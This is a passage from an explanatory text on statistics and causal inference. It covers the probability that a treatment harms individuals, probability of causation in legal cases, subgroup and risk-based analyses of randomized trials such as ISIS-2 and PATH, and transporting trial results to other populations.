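A survey can also count against monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms nobody. If that assumption holds, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate with nobody treated and the rate with everyone treated. The women's rate of 40% lies between those two rates, 21% and 49%, but the men's rate of 70% is above both.

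### Does the probability of harm matter to the decision?

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man should be seriously concerned about a 21% chance that it will kill him. Dawid and Senn would treat both sexes, because their rule is to treat whenever the subgroup's average effect is positive. This rule produces the most recoveries possible for a doctor who knows nothing else about the patients. They compare it with a rule based on the maxim "first, do no harm", which is to treat only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the 49% probability of benefit is less than three times the 21% probability of harm, so a doctor following this second rule would leave them untreated, and 210 of every thousand men would recover instead of 490.

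The disagreement depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If a doctor considers it w times as bad, she should treat when the probability of benefit is more than w times the probability of harm. If w is 1, this means p > q, and the trial gives her enough information to decide. If w is 3, she should treat only if the probability of harm is below 14%. The trial results don't determine whether it is, so she would need the survey or some further assumption. In this example, the distinction doesn't change her decision until w exceeds about 2.3, because even in the population with the most harm, the drug saves 2.3 patients for every one it kills.

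Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm that correspond to these positions. In the counterfactual sense, a treatment harms a patient if she does worse with it than she would have done without it. In the interventionist sense, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment that has worse results, on average, among people who share her known relevant characteristics. A controlled experiment can detect interventionist harm directly, but counterfactual harm depends partly on how the patient would have done under the other choice, which nobody can observe.

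Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but most of their arguments are against giving extra weight to counterfactual harm. Such a policy will generally lead to more deaths, because it sometimes means rejecting the treatment with the higher survival rate. Nobody could check whether the policy had achieved its aim either, since patients never learn which of the four kinds they were. When the data give only a range for the probability of harm, doctors also need a rule for choosing a treatment. Preparing for the worst case and minimizing the greatest possible regret are two such rules, and they can lead to different choices.

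Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "do no harm" justifies giving extra weight to harm by action. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang argued in 2022 that the maxim means doctors should treat harm by action as worse than harm by omission. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that under modern medical ethics, doctors must also avoid imposing undue risks and are judged by a standard of due care. When trials show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one, doctors may prescribe either, even though some patients would probably have done better on the other.

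Dawid and Senn have the better argument about the choice as Mueller and Pearl describe it. A man who knows only his sex has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. Learning that the drug kills some men doesn't change either number. He has a reason to refuse only if he would rather die of the disease than of the drug. Some people may feel that way, and a doctor should respect a patient's refusal, but a health ministry would find it hard to justify 280 extra deaths per thousand men on those grounds. Similarly, in the trial with 10% deaths in each arm, a patient who wants pain relief has a 90% chance of surviving whether or not the drug kills some people and saves others.

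The probability of harm can still give researchers a reason to investigate. If they found a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug would kill, doctors could withhold the drug from those men, and 70% of men would recover. Dawid and Senn do not object to this, because a doctor who knew the marker would be choosing treatment by its average effect in each subgroup.

In the example, the men's preferences would be the marker. Sarvet and Stensrud prove in the *Rejoinder* that, under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, the two approaches always detect harm in the same cases. If the combined data prove that the drug kills some patients who would otherwise live, they also prove that it raises the death rate either among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. Here it raises the death rate among men who would avoid it from 30% to 100%. A doctor could therefore ask each man what he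 would choose and act on the answer, without calculating a probability of counterfactual harm. This works only if men at the clinic choose as the men in the survey did, which seems unlikely once they have heard the results.

### Predicting one person's effect

A statistician could instead give a range for an individual effect, which in the drug trial is +1 (benefit), 0 (no difference) or −1 (harm). A 95% prediction interval is a range that includes the true effect for at least 95% of people. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, worked out which intervals a trial can justify. Because the trial doesn't show how many patients have each effect, the interval has to include the true effect for at least 95% of people under every mixture that fits the results.

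For most trials, the only valid interval runs from −1 to +1, which is useless because it covers every possibility. This happens whenever the recovery rates in both arms lie between 5% and 95%, even if the trial has a million patients. In the drug trial, as many as 49% of patients might benefit, so the interval has to include +1, and as many as 21% might be harmed, so it also has to include −1.

The interval can be narrower when outcomes are very lopsided. For example, if fewer than 5% of patients recover without treatment, the drug can't harm more than 5%, so the interval can leave out −1. An interval containing only +1 would require an average effect of at least 95 percentage points.

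Zhang and Richardson also simulated a trial with 50,000 participants, in which a drug cures 3% of people, hurts 1% and makes no difference to the other 96%. About 3.0% recovered with the drug and 1.0% without it. The estimated average effect was 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 2.2, so the drug clearly works on average. But the 95% prediction interval for one person's effect contains only zero.

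The two results are compatible because the confidence interval describes the mean over everyone, while the prediction interval has to be right for 95% of individuals. Anyone the drug affects must recover either with it or without it, but not both, so the affected share can't exceed 3.0% plus 1.0%, or about 4%. A forecast of "no effect" is therefore right for about 96% of people. But an average effect above zero means that the treatment affects somebody, so it is misleading to suggest, as Zhang and Richardson do, that a result like this can count as evidence that it affects nobody.

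The simulated drug might still be worth taking, because it triples the chance of recovery. A patient with a fatal disease would be unlikely to refuse a cheap and otherwise safe drug just because it would probably make no difference. The choice of 95% also matters, because with the same results a 98% interval would have to include +1 as well as zero, and a 99% interval would have to include −1 too. The two recovery rates are more informative for a decision than any of these intervals.

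Continuous outcomes have the same problem. Suppose 97.5% of treated patients live between 2 and 12 more years, and 97.5% of untreated patients live between 1 and 9. For at least 95% of patients, the individual effect lies between a loss of 7 years (2 − 9) and a gain of 11 (12 − 1). Zhang and Richardson show that a less cautious method can't narrow this interval much, because a valid interval has to allow for patients who would do very well under one treatment and very badly under the other. Researchers can narrow it by assuming that patients who do well under one treatment tend to do well under the other, or they can look for evidence of this by giving the same person both treatments in turn, if the condition allows it.

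### Attribution in court

A trial also sets a limit on the chance that the drug was the reason a treated patient recovered. She must be either someone who recovers both ways or someone who recovers only with the drug. The chance that the drug made the difference is therefore the probability of benefit divided by p. Since the probability of benefit is at least p − q, that chance is at least:

(p − q) / p = 1 − q/p = 1 − 1/RR

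Here RR is the relative risk, p/q. In the drug trial, RR is 49/21, or about 2.3, so the chance is at least 57%. The chance could be as high as 100% if nobody would recover both with and without the drug. Under monotonicity, it is exactly 57%.

This calculation applies to someone whom chance assigned to the drug. In *Probability of Root Cause*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities. The probability of causation is the chance that a person who would recover with the drug would not recover without it. The probability of necessity is the same chance among people who took the drug and recovered. The two are equal if taking the drug is unrelated to how people would fare with or without it, as in a randomized trial, but they can differ when patients choose for themselves. Among Mueller and Pearl's women, the probability of causation is 57%, but the probability of necessity is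 100% for those who chose the drug in the survey, because none of them would have recovered without it.

In a lawsuit, the outcome is usually an illness and the treatment is an exposure, such as a chemical or a drug with side effects. The same formula applies, with p and q as the rates of illness among exposed and unexposed people. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US federal judges, separates general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a particular person. In the third edition's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that epidemiology addresses general causation. Courts must also decide specific causation, as in the Lipitor cases, often with little evidence except group data.

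In a US civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may ban a substance on a very low probability of harm but a court must require more than 50%. Since 1 − 1/RR exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2, lawyers turned the formula into a rule that a plaintiff needs a relative risk above two. The *Manual*'s first edition (1994) gave 2.0 as the threshold, Tortini reports, and defence lawyers soon adopted it. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* includes *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two.

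The rule is sound in one direction only. If the relative risk is above two, and the studies are unbiased and apply to people like the plaintiff, exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's disease. But 1 − 1/RR is the minimum probability of causation, so a relative risk below two doesn't show that exposure probably wasn't the cause. Suppose 150 of every thousand exposed workers develop a disease by age 75, against 100 of every thousand unexposed workers. The relative risk is 1.5 and the minimum is 33%. The true probability could be 100%, if exposure caused all 150 cases and prevented the 100 that would otherwise have occurred. It would be very strange for a poison to prevent so many cases, and a defendant could reasonably ask the court to assume that the exposure protects nobody, which would make the probability exactly 33%.

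The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that, even under this assumption, an exposure can bring on a disease earlier in people who would have developed it anyway. In the same example, the exposure might have caused 50 additional cases and also brought on the other 100 several years early. It would then have contributed to all 150, yet the totals at age 75 would be the same as if it had contributed to only 50. The formula gives the chance that a sick worker would otherwise have been free of the disease at 75, but the court may want to know the chance that he would otherwise have been free of it on the day he fell ill.

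Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) reports that the epidemiology chapter in later versions of the *Manual* named earlier onset as a situation in which doubled risk does not give a reliable probability of causation. The post disputes this, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for particular periods after first exposure.

Analyzing each period separately helps in some cases but doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose ten unexposed workers fall ill every year, and exposure brings every case after the first year forward by exactly one year. The exposed group has extra cases in the first year, when the second year's cases arrive early. After that, it has ten a year, like the unexposed group, because the following year's cases replace those that moved forward. An exposed worker who falls ill in the fifth year does so when the relative risk is one,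 even though exposure made him ill a year earlier. To find out how many cases an exposure hastened, epidemiologists need to know something about how the disease develops, as well as the rates.

The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the current, fourth edition of the *Manual* on December 31, 2025 (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025, in *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*). The Center says that every chapter from the previous edition was extensively revised or has new authors. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* made a quick comparison of the epidemiology chapters and found that much of the third edition's material had carried over. The earlier warning about doubled risk is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guide to the current chapter.

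## Subgroup and risk-based analyses of randomized trials

Researchers often divide a trial's participants into groups to see where the treatment did more or less good than average. The simplest method divides them by one characteristic at a time, such as sex or diabetes, and compares treated with untreated patients in each group. This gives an average effect for each subgroup, but these averages are easy to misread.

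The best-known warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial of emergency treatments for suspected heart attacks. The trial enrolled 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals and gave a random half of them aspirin for a month. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports that within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of heart attacks, strokes or other vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the *Lancet*'s editors wanted to publish a table of subgroup results, and the trialists agreed on condition that its first line divided the patients by star sign.

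| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | 9% increase |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% reduction |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 | 23% reduction |

The trialists argued that the overall result is the best estimate of aspirin's effect on a Gemini, even though the trial included many Geminis. A doctor who took the subgroup figures literally would withhold aspirin from Geminis and Libras.

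Low statistical power is one reason subgroup analyses mislead. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, and the drug works equally well in everyone. If researchers split the patients into two equal halves, each half has only about a 50% chance of giving a statistically significant result. In about three-quarters of such trials, at least one half will therefore seem not to benefit. Comparing the halves directly is also difficult, because the difference between their estimates has twice the standard error of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the drug's overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients.

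The EBCTCG, a group that pools the results of breast cancer trials, gives an invented example in which 40 of 1,000 treated patients die, against 60 of 1,000 untreated patients. Among patients born on even dates, 18 treated and 22 untreated patients die. Among those born on odd dates, the deaths are 22 and 38. The treatment seems almost to halve mortality in the odd-date group and to do little in the even-date group. Chance alone would produce a contrast at least this large about one time in eight.

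The other reason is multiple testing. In ISIS-2, the estimates for Gemini and Libra and for the other ten signs are about three standard errors apart. If the trialists had named those two signs in advance, chance would have produced such a gap only about once in 400 trials. But twelve signs make 66 pairs, and a search for a striking result could also have included single signs or groups of three. The EBCTCG reports a similar search in ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The largest reduction in deaths in the first day or so was among Leos, at 71% against 30% overall. For deaths in the first week, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant benefit.

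Subgroups based on medical characteristics can produce results that are as false as the star-sign result but sound reasonable. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to reduce deaths among diabetics, or among patients who had had a heart attack before the trial. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group noted that these two contrasts were about as large as the astrological one, and doubted them. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another one in hospital, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo, so it would be surprising if aspirin did not improve their survival.

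Some subgroup results deserve more trust. ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, which dissolves clots, and the trialists planned from the start to compare patients by how soon they received it. The drug cut the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours of the onset of pain, and by about half as much in those treated later. The trialists had reason to expect this because animal experiments suggested that the drug would help only if given early. When they pooled six trials, the reduction was 31% for treatment within three hours and 14% for treatment after six.

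Even a sound subgroup result may not be the right figure for a patient. When there is little sign that effects really differ between subgroups, the trialists recommended estimating the effect in an unusual subgroup by giving more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data. This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's advice to move a forecast towards the class average. And a doctor can't work out what to expect for a diabetic woman over 70 from separate results for women, diabetics and people over 70.

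### Dividing patients by risk

Researchers can combine patients' characteristics to predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome without treatment, rather than analyzing the characteristics one at a time. They then compare the treatment's effect at different levels of risk. Patients in the same trial often differ greatly in risk, and these differences alone can justify treating them differently.

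Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter but causes a serious bleed in one patient in a hundred.

| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Gain, in percentage points | Patients treated per heart attack prevented | Gain minus the 1-point risk of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 200 | −0.5 |
| 4% | 3% | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 40 | +1.5 |
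| 40% | 30% | 10 | 10 | +9 |

If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk is above 4%. If a patient considers a bleed half as bad, the threshold falls to 2%. The relative effect is the same in every row, so if a trial reported only "a 25% reduction", readers could not tell that some participants would have been better off without the drug.

*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus et al., 2020) gives the example of RITA-3, a trial that compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with unstable heart disease. Death or a heart attack within five years was about eight times as common in the highest-risk eighth of patients as in the lowest-risk quarter. Early invasive treatment helped on average, and the highest-risk patients benefited greatly, but the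 lower-risk half did not benefit.

Kent and colleagues add that subgroup analyses based on one variable usually miss such patterns. Men and women, for example, may differ slightly in average risk, but each group contains a wide mix of low-risk and high-risk patients.

### When the relative effect is constant

The calculation in the table is valid only if the drug cuts risk by the same proportion at every level of risk. Researchers often assume this because relative effects tend to vary less than absolute ones, but the assumption can fail in several ways.

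Researchers measure relative effects on different scales, and a treatment's effect can't be constant across levels of risk on all of them. ISIS-2 reported changes in the odds of death, meaning deaths divided by survivors. For a patient at 2% risk, cutting the odds by a quarter is almost the same as cutting the risk by a quarter. For a patient at 40% risk, it lowers the risk to 33%, a drop of 7 percentage points instead of the 10 from cutting the risk by a quarter. A doctor who reads an odds ratio as a risk ratio will overestimate the benefit for the sickest patients.

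The relative effect also varies if patients are at risk for different reasons and the treatment acts on only one of those reasons. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025), a review of trial reanalyses, gives an example about strokes. Some people have a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and a clot can pass through it to the brain. In six pooled trials, closing the hole cut the rate of further strokes by more than half. But about 15% of the patients had probably had a stroke for some other reason, and they gained nothing from the operation and had more complications.

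Some patients are too ill for the treatment to help. In a trial of implanted defibrillators for heart failure, patients were ranked from lowest to highest risk and divided into fifths, and most of the reduction in deaths occurred in the third and fourth fifths. A doctor who assumed a constant relative effect would have expected the largest reduction in the top fifth. Selby and colleagues suggest that patients at extremely high risk often have irreversible disease, or other conditions that would lead to the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent.

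The treatment may also cause some of the events it is meant to prevent. If an operation cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter but itself causes a heart attack in 1% of patients, it raises a 2% risk to about 2.5% and lowers a 40% risk to about 31%. Kent and colleagues think something like this could explain the RITA-3 results.

Researchers can check for all of these by comparing relative effects across levels of risk, although these comparisons also have low power. The reference class problem also affects predicted risk, since one model might give two patients the same risk of 40% while another gives them 30% and 50%.

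### Modelling risk and modelling effects

The PATH statement, which a panel of 16 experts drew up, calls this approach risk modelling and distinguishes it from effect modelling. Both use a formula that gives each patient a score, which a standard function then converts into a probability. In risk modelling, the researchers first summarize a patient's characteristics in one risk score, r. They then estimate how the outcome depends on r and on treatment, T, which is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others:

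score = a + bT + cr + d(r × T)

The number d shows whether the relative effect changes with risk. If it is zero, the relative effect is constant. In effect modelling, each characteristic x can change the effect of treatment separately:

score = a + bT + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + d₁(x₁ × T) + d₂(x₂ × T) + …

Effect modelling can detect differences in response that risk modelling misses, such as when two patients at equal risk respond differently because only one has inflammation. But it has to estimate a separate d for every characteristic, so it has the same problems as one-variable subgroup analysis. Kent and colleagues warn that it can appear to find groups who benefit and groups who are harmed even when the treatment has no effect on anyone.

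They therefore recommend risk modelling when a trial has found an overall effect, preferably with a risk score that other researchers developed on different patients. If no such score exists, the researchers can build one from the trial, but they should use both arms. A score built from untreated patients alone partly fits chance variation in their outcomes, so untreated patients with high scores will have done worse than their true risk implied, and those with low scores will have done better. Treated patients' outcomes did not affect the score, so the treatment will seem to help high-risk patients and harm low-risk ones more than it does.

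The panel recommended effect modelling only for characteristics already supported by strong evidence, which it expected to be rare. It advised against choosing characteristics by testing them one at a time, and wanted researchers to shrink their estimates towards zero to allow for overfitting. For decisions about patients, it put absolute gains ahead of relative ones.

Selby and colleagues examined how researchers had applied this guidance. They found 65 reports, published between January 2020 and July 2024, that cited the PATH statement and together reanalysed 162 trials. They rated each claim of effect heterogeneity on criteria such as how many characteristics the researchers had tested, whether earlier evidence supported them, and whether the model had worked in other patients.

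| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Authors claimed effect heterogeneity | 23 | 31 |
| Reviewers judged the claim credible | 20 (87% of claims) | 10 (32% of claims) |

In 24 of the 65 reports (37%), the variation was credible and large enough to support different treatment for different patients. In one trial, for example, the blood thinner apixaban roughly halved the rate of dangerous clots in people with cancer. Only the third of patients at highest risk benefited, while the other two-thirds had more bleeding and no fewer clots. Surgery for prostate cancer lowered mortality substantially overall, but in the lowest-risk quarter of today's patients it would prevent only about two deaths from the disease per thousand men over 15 years.

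The 37% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all trials with important variation. Researchers who cite the PATH statement are probably more likely to work on trials where they expect to find some, and Kent is an author of both the statement and the review. The 87% for risk modelling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in 12 of the 20 credible cases only the absolute effect varied. That follows from arithmetic whenever patients differ in risk and the relative effect is constant. Such variation still matters to patients, but it doesn't show that their bodies respond differently to the drug.

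Effect models considered a median of 17 characteristics, and only 10 of the 41 analyses checked their results in separate data. Nine of the ten credible claims had passed such a check. Some of the other results contradicted each other. Two groups applied the same method to the same two blood-pressure trials, but only one found effect heterogeneity. In another report, the result changed with the random seed.

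### Machine learning

Many newer effect models use machine learning to search for combinations of characteristics without researchers having to name them first. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin for acute stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. In the main test, they trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and checked its predictions on the remaining third.

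One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, pairs treated and untreated patients with the same predicted effect and treats the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed effect. The score is how often the model correctly ranks two pairs whose observed effects differ, so guessing would score 0.5. One version of a random forest scored 0.972 on the patients it was trained on and 0.491 on new patients from the same trial. No method scored above 0.524 on the new patients. Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because luck accounts for much of the difference between two people's outcomes. The random forest's near-perfect training score therefore suggests that it had fit chance differences in those patients' outcomes.

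The methods may have failed because aspirin's effect hardly varies with the characteristics the trials recorded, such as age, blood pressure and stroke severity. In simulations, some of the simpler methods recovered varying effects when the model had the right form, but the methods failed when the recorded characteristics had little influence on the effect. A stroke patient would have no reason to prefer any of the 17 predictions to the trial's average.

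Machine learning has done better with oxygen levels for patients on ventilators. Selby and colleagues describe a model that researchers built on one trial and then checked in a second. It separated patients who were more likely to survive with lower oxygen levels from those who did better with higher levels, although earlier trials had found no difference on average.

### Counting responders

All these methods estimate averages for groups of similar people. But doctors who see some patients recover on a drug and others stay ill often conclude that the drug works for some individuals and not for others. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) remark in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that such observations encourage the belief that treatment can be personalized. Researchers express this belief in numbers when they count "responders", which in depression trials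 often means patients whose symptom scores fall by at least half.

The statistician Stephen Senn has long argued that these counts include ordinary fluctuation as if it were individual response. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) lists sources of improvement besides the drug. Some patients recover on their own, some respond to placebo, and many join a trial when their symptoms are unusually bad and would have returned towards their usual level anyway.

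Responder counts can be misleading, as some figures from their article show. On a common depression scale, patients taking placebo improve by 8.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Suppose every patient starts at 24 points, so that a responder has to improve by 12, and a drug adds 2 points to everyone's improvement, about the average effect of antidepressants. If improvements follow a bell curve, 34% of patients will respond on placebo and 44% on the drug.

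The drug works equally well for all patients, so neither the 44% nor the extra 10% is the share of patients for whom it works. The extra 10% would have improved by between 10 and 12 points on placebo, and the additional 2 points from the drug take them over the threshold.

Symptoms also vary from one occasion to the next. If 70% of people with a headache feel better two hours after taking a pill, the pill may always work for 70% of people, or it may work for everyone 70% of the time. A patient whose first pill fails should look for another treatment in the first case and try the pill again in the second. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by treating each person once, but they can with an n-of-1 trial, in which they treat the same person repeatedly.

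### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Comparing the spread of outcomes in the two arms of an ordinary trial gives one clue about whether individual effects vary. If a drug adds the same amount to everyone's improvement, it shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread, so the standard deviation should be the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. A real difference would show that the effect varies.

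Volkmann and colleagues made this comparison for antidepressants, using 169 placebo-controlled trials with 58,687 patients. The standard deviation with the drug was 1.01 times that with placebo (95% interval 1.00 to 1.02). If the drug's effect on a patient is unrelated to how much she would improve on placebo, individual effects have a standard deviation of only about 1 point, and nearly every patient would gain between 0 and 4 points. Estimates of the smallest improvement that matters to patients range from 3 to 7 points, so few people would benefit noticeably.

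The calculation changes if the two are related. In general:

variance with drug = SDₚ² + SDₑ² + 2ρ × SDₚ × SDₑ

Here SDₚ is the standard deviation of improvement on placebo, SDₑ is the standard deviation of the individual effects, and ρ is the correlation between them. The two arms have equal variances if SDₑ is zero, or if SDₑ = −2ρ × SDₚ, which is possible whenever ρ is negative. Two invented drugs, each tested on equal numbers of two types of patient, illustrate this.

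| | Improvement on placebo | Improvement on drug A | Improvement on drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Second type | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Mean | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Drug A helps everyone by 2 points. Drug B helps the first type of patient by 10 points and makes the second type worse by 6. In both trials, half the treated patients improve by 6 points and half by 14, so the results are identical.

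Volkmann and colleagues accept that they can't rule out large differences between patients, but they consider them unlikely because the correlation would have to be strong. Yet with a placebo standard deviation of 7.7, a correlation of only about −0.42 would completely hide individual effects with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If those effects followed a bell curve around the average of 2, more than a fifth of patients would gain over 7 points and more than a third would do worse on the drug than on placebo. Some negative correlation is plausible, since people who would recover fully on placebo have nothing left to gain. Still, the correlation would have to cancel the extra variation almost exactly, while a nearly constant effect requires no such coincidence.

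Estimates of how much responses to antipsychotic drugs vary can depend on whether patients who improve more on placebo are assumed to gain more or less from the drug. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) describes an analysis of 17,202 people with schizophrenia in which responses varied less with antipsychotics than with placebo. The researchers had assumed that patients who improve more on placebo also gain more from the drug, but they later found evidence that these patients gain less. When they reanalysed data from the same patients, responses varied more with the drug than with placebo.

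## The same intervention tried in several places

A school district or hospital that is considering a new intervention usually has to rely on a trial run somewhere else. Carrying a trial's result over to a different population or place is called transport. The simplest method uses the trial's subgroup average effects. If the trial estimated the effect for each type of person, and the new site knows how many of each type it has, the site can recombine those effects in its own proportions:

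effect in the target = sum, over types of people, of (effect for that type × that type's share of the target)

In symbols:

Δ* = Σ Δ(z) × P*(z), summed over every type z

Here Δ(z) is the average effect the trial found for type z, P*(z) is that type's share of the target population, and Δ* is the predicted average effect in that population.

Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in young people and lowers it by 2 points in old people. In a city where 80% of people are young, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 points. In a city where 20% are young, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4 points. If fewer than one person in six is young, the treatment lowers the average score.

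The method works only if the trial included every type of person in the target population, and it makes the estimate less precise. If the trial took place in the younger city, old people were a fifth of the participants but carry four-fifths of the weight in the prediction for the older city. The standard error of that prediction is about 1.8 times that of the trial's own average, assuming that outcomes vary equally in both age groups. The prediction of 0.4 points for the older city might therefore be too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

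### When people of the same type respond differently

Reweighting assumes that each type responds alike in both places. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) examine this assumption by imagining a trial in Los Angeles whose results officials want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Reweighting by age gives the right answer if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. But suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers instead reweight by language skills, which tend to improve with age but don't affect the treatment or the outcome.

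The figures from the earlier example show how wrong reweighting can be. Suppose half of Los Angeles is young, and 20% of the young and 80% of the old have strong language skills. The average effect in the city is 4 points, but it is 0.4 points among people with strong skills, most of whom are old, and 7.6 among the rest. In New York, 68% of people have strong skills, so reweighting predicts an effect of 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 7.6, or about 2.7 points. The true effect depends on why more people in New York have strong skills.

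| Why more New Yorkers have strong skills | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same ages as in Los Angeles, but people learn earlier | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 80% of people are old, and skills improve with age as in Los Angeles | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The researchers should not have adjusted the Los Angeles result in the first case, and should have adjusted it much more in the second. They can't determine which case they are in from data on language skills, however many people they survey.

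Pearl and Bareinboim therefore want researchers to write down where they think the two places differ. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A selection diagram adds square nodes, labelled S, that point to whatever might work differently in the two places. In the first row of the table, S points to language skills, because New Yorkers acquire them sooner, and in the second row it points to age.

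A researcher who draws an arrow from S to age but not to the outcome is assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If she suspects that New York's hospitals give the treatment less skilfully, she has to add an arrow from S to the outcome, and reweighting by age is then no longer justified. If S points to every variable, the trial can't help predict the effect in the target.

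The formula also has to change if the treatment affects the characteristic used for reweighting. A heart drug may work partly by lowering cholesterol, so a patient's cholesterol during treatment, unlike their age, can depend on the drug. To predict how many treated patients in the target population will fall ill, researchers need the cholesterol levels that people there reach on the drug. They can get these from patients there who already take it, provided that no unrecorded factor influences both who takes the drug and how their cholesterol responds.

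A selection diagram shows only the differences that the person drawing it has thought of. Once it is drawn, mathematical rules determine whether the effect in the target can be calculated from the trial combined with ordinary data from the target, and by what formula.

### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the local conditions that an intervention needs to work. For example, many governments pay poor parents to send their children to school. The payments can raise attendance only if there is a school within reach and the parents want the money more than they object to schooling. A trial's average effect therefore depends on both the intervention and how many participants had the support factors.

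Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss California's class-size reduction as a policy failure in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In a large randomized trial in Tennessee in the 1980s, young pupils in classes of 13 to 17 did better than pupils in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996 California began paying its schools to cut classes for the same age group from about 30 pupils to 20. Almost every district did so at once, and they had to hire many teachers who lacked experience or full qualifications and use rooms meant for other purposes. The gains were disappointing. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin estimated in 2009 that smaller classes had raised test scores in California, but that the influx of inexperienced, uncertified teachers had offset some of the benefit.

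Reweighting by pupils' characteristics would not have predicted this. Reweighting by teacher quality might have helped, but only if the Tennessee trial had included enough poorly prepared teachers to show what small classes achieve with them. Even a successful trial in a few Californian schools could have been misleading, because a few schools can add classes without exhausting the supply of good teachers. The full programme was large enough to exhaust that supply, which removed one of its support factors.

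Scale can even reverse an effect. Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton give the example of a new way of using fertilizer that raises cocoa yields. Farmers in a small trial earn more because they have more cocoa to sell at the going price. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price may fall so far that they all earn less.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that reweighting corrects only for differences between places in how common each type is. The same characteristic can also increase the effect in one place and reduce it in another. Extra tutoring may make ordinary lessons more effective in one school system by helping pupils review the material. In another, classmates may look down on pupils who need it, so that they lose confidence and do worse. An analyst who used the first system's results to adjust for the amount of tutoring in the second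 would move the prediction in the wrong direction. The route from cause to effect may also be missing in the new place, as when a government offers payments for clinic visits where there are no clinics.

### Do randomized trials deserve special status?

In 2018, Deaton and Cartwright included such problems in a broader critique of randomized trials. They argued that "any special status for RCTs is unwarranted", because the best method depends on the question and on what researchers already know. Randomization makes the groups alike on average over many repetitions, but in any one trial they can differ by chance in ways that matter. Trials are popular because they require few assumptions about how the treatment works, but Deaton and Cartwright think this advantage disappears when someone applies the result in a new place. Doing so requires knowledge of causes, which often has to come from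 other kinds of study.

They illustrate the point with two schools, St Joseph's and St Mary's, in a trial of a classroom innovation. The innovation worked on average, but St Joseph's considered it a failure. If St Mary's has similar pupils and a similar curriculum, its teachers may learn more by visiting St Joseph's than from the average. This is the reference class problem again, a choice between a single close match and a large, mixed group. The visit would be most useful if it revealed a cause, such as a clash with the timetable that St Mary's shares, because a poor year at one school could otherwise be bad luck. Subramanian, Kim and Christakis (2018), in *The “average” treatment effect*, agreed with much of the critique but thought that variation among the people inside a trial was the more neglected problem.

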